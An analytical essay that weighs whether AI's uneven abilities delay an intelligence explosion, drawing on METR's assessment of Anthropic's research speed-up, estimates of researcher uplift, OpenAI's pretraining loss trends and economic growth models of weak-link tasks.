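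Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what AI can do alone in real research, but the true gap may be several times smaller than 33-fold or 41-fold. For the delay argument, the size of the gap matters less than whether real horizons are growing. If the gap stays fixed at eightfold, real horizons trail benchmark horizons by only three doublings, or about 13 months at the recent growth rate of METR's horizon.

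#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends suggested. Google published figures for only one period, so its data can't show a trend.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks look better. In March its agents succeeded at 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours, and in October they succeeded at 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a given low success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. In Tadepalli's model, AI learns new research tasks fast enough for an explosion unless the time horizon takes about 15 months or more to double. OpenAI's figures for real work show it doubling in less than half that time, if the tasks researchers delegated didn't change much.

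The two trends are compatible. Agents can get much better at long jobs that they used to fail almost every time, while ambiguous requests and broken tools still make them fail short ones. Those short failures don't necessarily slow research much, because a person can quickly notice that a 15-minute task has gone wrong and ask again. A failure that nobody notices until the end of a week-long experiment wastes far more time, and in such cases the agent's judgement matters more than the length of the task.

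### Choosing directions, judging evidence and changing course

AI has improved most clearly at proposing research directions. Agents' first hypotheses impressed the reviewers of the two NeurIPS projects, and ideas from Codex had reached one of OpenAI's main models by November. Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. This is close to a basic form of research taste, though comparing two existing ideas is easier than finding one worth months of work.

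*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at picking promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. The human authors had also thought of the agents' first hypotheses early on. These ideas are useful, but they aren't evidence that agents could find what the experts found later.

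Judging evidence seems to be a more serious weakness. Kirgis and colleagues point to their earlier tests, in which models became more accurate on standard benchmarks but remained poor at telling whether they had succeeded. An agent that can't tell a sound result from a lucky one will abandon good ideas and keep bad ones. Running more experiments doesn't solve this, because the agent would have the same trouble judging the new results.

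The difficulty also appeared when the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software that ran the agents, using records of earlier failures. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and did not fix the fundamental problems.

AI agents show the least sign of improvement at changing course. All the agents in the NeurIPS test made small corrections, but none abandoned an approach once it had settled on one, even though they could all have had a subagent start fresh at any time. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test that suggests a wider problem. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played a complex board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they learned, but none of them improved.

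Even members of the team disagree about the causes. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame a tendency to lock on to an early belief, which Asawa and colleagues also saw in their tests of learning from experience. If locking on is the cause, the same weakness probably makes AI bad at learning on the job, and solving one problem may help with the other.

More reasoning reduces some of these weaknesses. In trial runs with Claude Opus 4.8's extended reasoning turned off, the agents only skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. With it on, they did better at both but still didn't change course. The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may do better, and repeating the test on them would be the most direct way to find out.

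Since the AI reviewers found many of the real flaws, a company might begin to fix the agents' failure to act on criticism by training them with the reviewers' verdicts as a reward. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Somebody would have to give the same reviewers a mixture of good and bad unpublished papers to see whether they can tell the difference.

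## What the measured speed-up of AI research shows

AI agents that abandon good ideas too early can still be very useful in a company where people overrule them. Premise 4 of the delay argument is that people, money, computing power and reorganised work can't make up for AI's weaknesses. The most direct test of this premise is whether a company that pairs uneven AI with human researchers now improves its models faster than it used to. In May 2026 METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR concluded that something like this speed-up was probably happening at Anthropic.

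### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews.

METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so the company made about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two. Drawing on other evidence as well, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

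The estimate depends on including unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's own estimate, published with Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and METR attributes the difference to data from newer models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes roughly 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though it is very uncertain about that figure. If the pace of progress has exactly doubled, an 80% share means AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times its old level. METR thinks other causes played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025.

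Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR describes submitting a report of about 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the redactions. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

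Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up seems to begin around the time Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues were finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which ones worked.

People still do much of the work. Anthropic rates each kind of research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that AI is now at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but that Claude has not reached AL5 in any area. People oversee the 26% of the work that Claude leads. Premise 4 is about this arrangement, so a doubled pace would be strong evidence that people can cover for AI's weaknesses.

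METR also looked for anything that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

Anthropic sets its own threshold for this speed-up in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safety measures it plans to take as its models improve. A company can't be sure when it crosses such a threshold, because the faster pace has to be sustained and AI has to be the plausible cause. In August, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold, a judgment based partly on what it expects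 from its next models.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' work by much more, because that work is only one driver of progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

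Researcher uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift strictly. The company would be just as well off if its technical staff had no AI but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. This is worth much more than having four times as many staff, who would duplicate one another's work and need to coordinate.

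Cotra's first assumption is that progress comes from two sources, more training compute and better software, and that training compute kept growing at its old rate. Software then has to supply all of the extra progress. If software supplied a share s of progress before the speed-up, doubling the total requires software to improve

1 + 1/s

times as fast. If s was a half, software has to improve three times as fast, and if s was two thirds, 2.5 times. Cotra gets the same range, 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

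Second, Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally to software progress and combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of 2. To make software improve two to three times as fast, researchers need an uplift of about a factor of four to nine.

Finally, Cotra assumes that ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Since Anthropic has been progressing faster for months, Cotra raises the estimate for today to about ten, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

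This is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and the company as a whole doesn't speed up as much as an individual does.

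The second assumption matters most for the delay argument. If the elasticity between labour and experiments were 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the pace of software progress while experiments stayed the same, so a 2.5-fold rise would be impossible. If METR is right about the doubling and its cause, either good researchers can replace experiments fairly easily, or AI has also helped Anthropic run more experiments or get more out of each one. Whitfill and Wu could not settle this from company spending, but the redacted parts of METR's report might help settle it.

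Cotra argues that the speed-up could compound, because better models would help researchers build still better models sooner. By her naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year. Rodriguez gives the example of Anthropic, where the time needed for two years' worth of progress could halve repeatedly, from a year today to about six weeks.

Cotra's third assumption makes this harder than it sounds. Tadepalli estimated that research staff at leading AI companies doubled about every ten months. If that growth supported the old pace of software improvement, sustaining a pace 2.5 to 3 times as fast would require total research effort to double every three to four months. Effort would have to grow even faster for progress to keep accelerating. The Slack polls suggest that uplift doubled within a few months, which is roughly the required rate, but they are weak evidence.

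### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per day as they did before 2025. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. In a METR note from July, Thomas Kwa works out what the figure implies for researcher uplift if AI helps only with coding.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and suppose AI does nothing for the other half. If the elasticity between code and other work is 1, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. One might expect the answer to depend heavily on the elasticity, but it hardly does:

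| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding needed to explain the extra code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The answers are so similar because researchers can shift their time between coding and other work. If extra code is of little use without more of everything else, they spend less time coding, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for other work. If code can easily replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, so a smaller gain in speed explains the output.

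The calculation also bears on premise 4. If code and other work had to grow in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most have doubled the amount of code, because researchers would have had only twice as much time for the other work. The eightfold increase suggests that Anthropic's researchers get value from extra code even when people still do the rest. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is unlikely, since it would require coding to have become more than 23 times as fast.

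The inference fails if much of the extra code is worthless. AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. In METR's earlier trial of AI tools, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for that reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. AI may also help most with the code that matters least, such as a tool that draws a diagram of a project's tasks, which nobody would have written by hand. People may also write extra code because writing it with AI is fun.

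Allowing for these problems, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which weights labour slightly more than compute, to calculate that an uplift of 2.8 would make AI research overall about 1.8 times as fast, and an uplift of about 3.5 would make it twice as fast.

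Kwa's estimate for the spring and Cotra's for the autumn are far apart, and improvements in models between the two probably don't explain the whole gap. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would need 100 times as much code. If code output had doubled again to 16 times its old level, researchers would also have to do the rest of their work about six times as fast to reach a tenfold uplift. That work includes choosing experiments and interpreting results, which AI does much less well than coding. So either AI now helps a great deal with its weaker tasks, or the true uplift in October was well below ten. The second seems more likely, though an uplift below Kwa's 2.5 would be surprising because models have improved since the spring.

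METR's best-known productivity study found that experienced open-source developers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) published new estimates in February. Ten of the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect.

Those estimates are probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR they had kept some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One left out tasks that took 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. The original study is still a good reason to distrust the Slack polls, since its developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually slowed them down.

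### Other explanations for the doubling

The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the same test scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that Anthropic's progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Under Cotra's first two steps, that pace requires a researcher uplift of between 2.6 and 3.2, which is close to Kwa's figure. The public evidence is therefore more consistent if the speed-up is near the lower end of METR's range.

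According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR also repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version gave a doubling. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can weigh the redacted evidence against Ord's reading.

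Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its speed-up looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow, or that its models were less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' were. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that others have already shown to work, but its pace would fall once it reached the front. Since August 2025, OpenAI's version of the index has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as the rate that Epoch AI estimated from late 2024, which gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. However, Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

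A new training method can also speed up progress for a long time without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. According to Rodriguez, METR thinks a breakthrough, new data or a hiring spree could have started Anthropic's speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. But the faster trend Epoch AI found had lasted about two years by the time of its analysis, so Anthropic's one-year speed-up could still come mostly from a new training method.

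The index is another weak point because it favours tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and METR doesn't know whether messier work has sped up as much. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* adds that companies may simply be getting better at the measures themselves. But an index can also miss progress. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

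#### Spending and other inputs

Some critics attribute the speed-up to spending. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball of OpenAI reports the doubts of David Holtz, also of OpenAI, and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. Between them, Holtz and Krier complained of a lack of empirical rigour and observed that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending triples while progress doubles, each dollar buys a third less progress. This would fit Garicano and Imas's conclusion that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

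Ball adds that METR ruled out only training compute. Anthropic also uses a great deal of inference compute (the compute that runs finished models) to write code, design experiments and produce synthetic data. AI companies have expanded this use enormously since 2024.

This objection is compatible with METR's 80% figure, because companies use inference compute to get AI labour. But it changes what the figure means for an intelligence explosion, which in the strict sense has to continue with a fixed amount of hardware. A company whose AI researchers double its pace only while it keeps adding chips has not met that condition. The source of the extra labour doesn't matter for premise 4, however. Under that premise, money and compute can't make up for AI's weaknesses, but buying more AI labour is one way they might.

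#### Weak and strong recursion

Ball uses "weak recursion" for cases where a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, which has never happened, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball accepts that METR's study is good evidence of weak recursion in AI but sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified those tasks, guided by goals that managers had set.

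The distinction matters a great deal for who controls AI development, Ball's main concern, but less for speed. In Tadepalli's model, progress can keep accelerating while people do part of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. Ball also expects that weak recursion could bring a faster rise in AI's abilities over the coming year than any so far. But if people kept specifying the tasks, and specifying them well took as long as ever, their time would eventually limit the pace.

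### The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides a different kind of evidence. It gives the pretraining *loss* on the company's own code for each generation of its models. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is now below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40%, and a model with a loss of 0.76 would give it about 47%.

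In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these figures that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

The sevenfold acceleration isn't comparable to Anthropic's doubling. Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's gains in that period came from reasoning and other improvements made after pretraining, which the loss does not capture. Almost any real progress would look fast compared with so little improvement.

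Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary fits more text into each token, which makes each token harder to predict. The change could have hidden progress before 2026 and made the later fall look more sudden. Zvi doubts that the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI's newer models have also improved a lot on other tests.

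OpenAI attributes most of the 2026 acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, though AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. So the clearest speed-up at OpenAI is weaker evidence than METR's finding at Anthropic that uneven AI can already drive progress. The two companies sped up at around the same time but attributed very different shares of the speed-up to AI. They may use AI differently, but neither has a good way to tell what would have happened without it.

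The fall in loss may matter more for premise 2, the claim that serious weaknesses will last for years. If research taste comes mostly from pretraining, as a Redwood Research author tentatively suggested in April, faster pretraining should also improve taste faster. OpenAI has not published results on taste that would test this.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He compares this with mathematics, where OpenAI's models suddenly began to solve open problems once the loss reached about 0.76. He acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments, but people have often missed simple ideas in the field for years. Unlike a mathematical proof, an idea for pretraining has to be tested with training runs, so AI could produce good ideas much faster than a company could test them.

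### How the speed-up changes the delay

If Anthropic's speed-up is real and AI caused most of it, the strongest version of premise 4 is false. AI that can't manage a research project would already have sped up AI research, because people manage the projects. This would hold even if the speed-up were only 1.4-fold. But uneven AI can speed up progress and still delay an intelligence explosion, because delay here means the extra time it takes compared with a world where AI is equally capable on average but more even.

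Kwa's model gives a rough idea of how much unevenness slows research. In the model, AI makes researchers eight times as fast at coding, which is half their work, and no faster at the other half. The average speed-up is 4.5, but the uplift is only 2.8. An AI that made them 4.5 times as fast at both halves would give an uplift of 4.5. By Greenblatt's formula, research would go 1.8 times as fast with the uneven AI as it did without AI, and 2.3 times as fast with the even one. Progress that takes three years with the even AI would therefore take nearly four with the uneven one. This comparison treats both AIs as fixed, while in reality the uneven one could learn its weak tasks and catch up.

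A faster pace also shortens the wait for a weakness to disappear, if the speed-up applies to that weakness. Suppose that at the old pace, AI's research taste would have taken four more years to match that of the best people. If taste now improves twice as fast, it will take two. If the speed-up applies only to tasks that are easy to grade, taste will still take four years, and AI's strengths will have pulled much further ahead by then. METR's index hardly measures taste, so we can't use it to tell which of these is happening.

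A single year of data is also too little to tell whether Anthropic has moved to a faster but steady pace or begun to accelerate continuously. At a steady doubled pace, it would make two more years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, by October 2027. If each two years' worth took half as long as the one before, as in Rodriguez's illustration, it would make six years' worth by mid-September 2027.

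## Whether the economy could transform while AI stays uneven

An economy needs people or machines to fold laundry, nurse patients and mend roofs, but a company can train AI models without robots that fold laundry. AI's lasting weaknesses are therefore more likely to affect essential work in the economy than in AI research, which makes premise 3 of the delay argument easier to defend for the economy. Growth rates are also hard to change. Jones's *AI and Our Economic Future* notes that the US economy has grown roughly 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, cars and the internet. But a transformation requires less than an intelligence explosion does, because an economy can change very fast while people still do much of the work.

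### Why growth follows the slowest tasks

The economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s that a string quartet needs as many players as it did in Beethoven's time. As factories make other goods cheaper, concerts become relatively expensive and take up a larger share of people's spending. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this "cost disease" to AI, and suggest that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

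Suppose half of all spending goes to tasks that machines do and half to tasks that only people can do. The elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, so more of one only partly makes up for less of the other. Machine output grows by 20% a year and human output by 1%.

| Year | Machine output | Human output | Machines' share of spending | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 9.7% |
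| 10 | 6.2 | 1.1 | 15% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 38 | 1.2 | 3% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 237 | 1.3 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

The economy's growth rate is roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by spending. The price of machine-made output falls faster than the quantity people buy rises, so its share of spending shrinks and overall growth falls toward the rate of the slow tasks. With an elasticity above 1, the machines' share would rise instead and growth would approach 20%.

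Computing has followed the first pattern. Jones observes that someone using a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s but is not 100 million times as productive.

In the example, growth is fastest at the start, when machines still account for half of spending. Essential tasks that hold back the rest, which economists call weak links, limit how long fast growth lasts but don't rule it out.

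### Projections from past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. They first ask what would happen if AI could do some set of tasks in unlimited quantity while everything else stayed the same. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output becomes

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

times as large, where σ is the elasticity. The table applies the formula to two of their cases, software and half of all paid labour, which stands for the work people do on computers. The 0.61 in the third row is the value in Epoch AI's GATE model.

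| Elasticity | Gain from unlimited software (2% of GDP) | Gain from automating half of labour (a third of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.61 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity, an AI that did half of all human work for free would make the economy less than a fifth larger. This result depends heavily on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, and Epoch AI cites 0.7 for US manufacturing. Neither estimate settles how large the gain would be, because the elasticity between capital and labour differs from the elasticity between tasks once firms can change which tasks they automate.

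The calculation also assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining human jobs and did them just as well, the same model would give a gain of about 48% instead of 19%. Many of them couldn't switch quickly, since an accountant needs years of training to become an electrician.

The formula gives the size of the gain but not how long it takes to arrive. An extra 19% spread over 30 years would be hard to notice. Over three years it would add about six percentage points to annual growth, far more than earlier technologies did. And even if weak links keep the rise in output small, workers who earn half of all wages would have to find something else to do.

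Jones and Tonetti then try to estimate how fast automation will happen, starting from the past. They calculate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. Firms switch a task from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) up to 2023 would not have happened.

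Jones and Tonetti based these estimates on ChatGPT's list of the essential tasks in each industry and its judgments of how far firms had automated each one in different years. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In the full model, better machines automate more tasks in both research and production, and the extra output funds more research. The model has two versions, with different assumptions about how fast machines improve.

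| | Machines improve as in business generally | All machines improve as computers have |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high by 2040 |
| Explosion, if people can eventually hand over every task | After 2100 | Shortly before 2060 |

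Growth speeds up in both cases, but slowly, because people still do some essential tasks. The real economy is already behind the faster path, in which growth runs at twice its usual rate from 2020. The projections are preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses another version of the fast scenario, in which growth is 13% in 2040.

Long-run growth depends heavily on whether machines can eventually do the last few tasks. If they could never do 5% of tasks, unlimited output on the other 95% would make the economy about 3.6 times as large. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. Their examples of such work include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten class. If machines eventually did everything, growth would explode.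 In the slower scenario, though, these futures look the same for 75 years, so whether machines ever do the last tasks has little bearing on the next decade.

Uneven ability causes the slowness in this model. Jones and Tonetti rank tasks by how good machines are at them compared with people, and firms automate them in that order. If machines were equally good at everything relative to people, nearly all tasks would become worth automating at about the same time. The model is therefore a mathematical version of the delay argument, and the length of the delay depends on how steeply machines' relative ability falls from their best task to their worst.

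They estimate that steepness from the history of machines such as combine harvesters and welding robots, each of which did only a few tasks. The main dispute is whether AI will follow the same pattern. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, likewise traces most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links. Mertens and colleagues found broad improvement in written work, which favours the optimists on desk jobs but isn't evidence about work such as running a kindergarten class.

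Another questionable number is the 0.5% a year at which people improve at their own tasks, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. An electrician with an expert AI to diagnose faults might get through far more jobs. Jones and Tonetti would count the diagnosis as a separate, automated task and the wiring as still human, so the electrician would gain only until wiring took up the whole day. The size of that gain depends on how much of such jobs is thinking.

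### Limits that better AI would not remove

Some limits have nothing to do with AI's abilities, such as how long clinical trials take. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest account of such limits in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have profound effects, but they expect those to take decades.

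They separate four steps that people often treat as one. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products with it, individuals and firms decide to use them, and finally organisations, habits and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each step, so a sudden advance in the first doesn't bring a sudden change in the last.

Safety concerns slow the middle steps in fields where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical techniques. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds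 of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis.

Practice in the real world is also slow. Self-driving cars improved in a loop somewhat like AlphaZero's games against itself. Better driving allowed more realistic tests, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades because early versions weren't safe enough to drive freely on the roads.

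Firms may have to reorganise before a technology raises productivity, even when it is safe and works well. Electric motors had little effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric one gained little. The large gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, hired differently and gave workers more autonomy.

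Liability is a related limit, because someone has to answer for a bridge design or a prescription, and an AI can't lose its licence or pay damages. A company could take on the risk and insure it, but an insurer would want a long record of how often the system fails, which takes years to build. Hardware is another limit. Even if someone wrote perfect software for a robot nurse tomorrow, manufacturers would still have to build millions of robots.

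Such limits are in principle separate from the delay that unevenness causes, but in practice the two overlap. Regulators and hospitals are cautious partly because AI fails in unexpected places, as Epic's tool did. An AI whose abilities followed the human pattern would be easier to test, because doing well on some cases would be better evidence that it would do well on the rest. Some slow adoption is therefore a reasonable response to unevenness.

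In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance quickly, and they deny that AI could remove the outside limits by improving its own design. When asked what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will be pretty much like 2025. That is unlikely to be true of mathematics or of work inside AI companies, but their claim is mainly about the wider economy.

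*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, disputes both the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and the idea of strict speed limits. The comparison with electricity is weak in one respect, because factories had to buy motors and rebuild their floors, whereas an office can use a new AI model on computers it already owns. A sufficiently able AI could also do some of the reorganising, or new firms built around AI could take customers from firms that were slow to change. Narayanan and Kapoor answer a version of this point by distinguishing availability from use. Even when a free product reaches everyone at once, people need time to change how they work.

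New firms can avoid an existing employer's habits more easily than they can avoid a law, so competition could transform advertising or accounting much sooner than medicine. Aviation may be the slowest to change, since air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology.

### The case for explosive growth

Labour has always limited growth because an economy can't manufacture more workers. Machines that could do every task would remove that limit, since the economy could use its output to build more of them. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that in many growth models, output then grows by 20% a year or more, and in some it becomes infinite in finite time.

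The simplest version has three ingredients. If machines do all the work, output is proportional to the stock of machines, and

growth rate = (share of output invested ÷ years of output the machines are worth) − share of machines that wear out each year.

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with an investment share of 20%, a capital stock worth two and a half years of output, and 5% annual depreciation. Growth is then 20%/2.5 − 5%, or 3% a year, so full automation is not enough by itself to produce rapid growth. If machines became cheap enough that the capital stock was worth only one year of output, growth would be 15%. If people also invested half of output, growth would be 45%, and the economy would double in less than two years.

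Explosive growth depends on machines becoming cheap and capable enough to make more machines. Making them takes mining, construction, transport and factory work, so AI's weakness at physical tasks matters more for explosive growth than for AI research. If AI could do every desk job but no manual work, growth would still be limited by how fast people could build.

Epoch AI expects broad automation of this kind to matter more than automated research. One reason is that little of past growth came from research and development (R&D). According to official US estimates, R&D by private firms added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour from 1988 to 2022. Adding public research brings the total to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the 1.9% annual growth. Increases in machinery and other capital per worker account for about half. The US also spends about 20 times as much on other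 labour as on research labour, so automating ordinary jobs should create the most value.

Some of these numbers can also be used to argue against the conclusion. Epoch AI estimates that output responds about five times as strongly to labour in general as to R&D. If labour in general costs 20 times as much in total, a dollar spent on research labour adds about four times as much to output as a dollar spent on other labour. The first million AI workers might then add the most to output by doing research. But rivals copy research, so the firm that pays for it keeps only part of the benefit, and companies may still assign their AI workers to ordinary jobs. It is also uncertain whether the official estimates understate R&D's contribution. Epoch AI accepts that an AI that did only R&D could add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

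In what Epoch AI calls a "general automation explosion", AI learns more and more tasks, mainly because companies buy more computing power. It disrupts one kind of work after another for years or decades before explosive growth arrives. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), by former Epoch AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, reviews the arguments about such growth. On the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, they reject an intelligence explosion as implausible but still expect an economy that doubles every year or two.

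The economy could thus transform without an intelligence explosion, and in Epoch AI's view it would probably do so before AI fully takes over research. But the delay argument still applies, because Epoch AI also expects AI to stay worse than people for a long time at tasks that complement its strengths. Epoch AI's researchers have disagreed about how long that period will last, and according to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, the disagreement stems from different interpretations of AI's uneven development.

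Weak links may also limit AI's benefits more than its harms. When production depends on many tasks, improving some achieves little while others lag, but disrupting any one of them does a lot of damage. Jones warns that someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software to attack the financial system. Uneven AI could therefore disrupt the economy badly before it raised incomes much.

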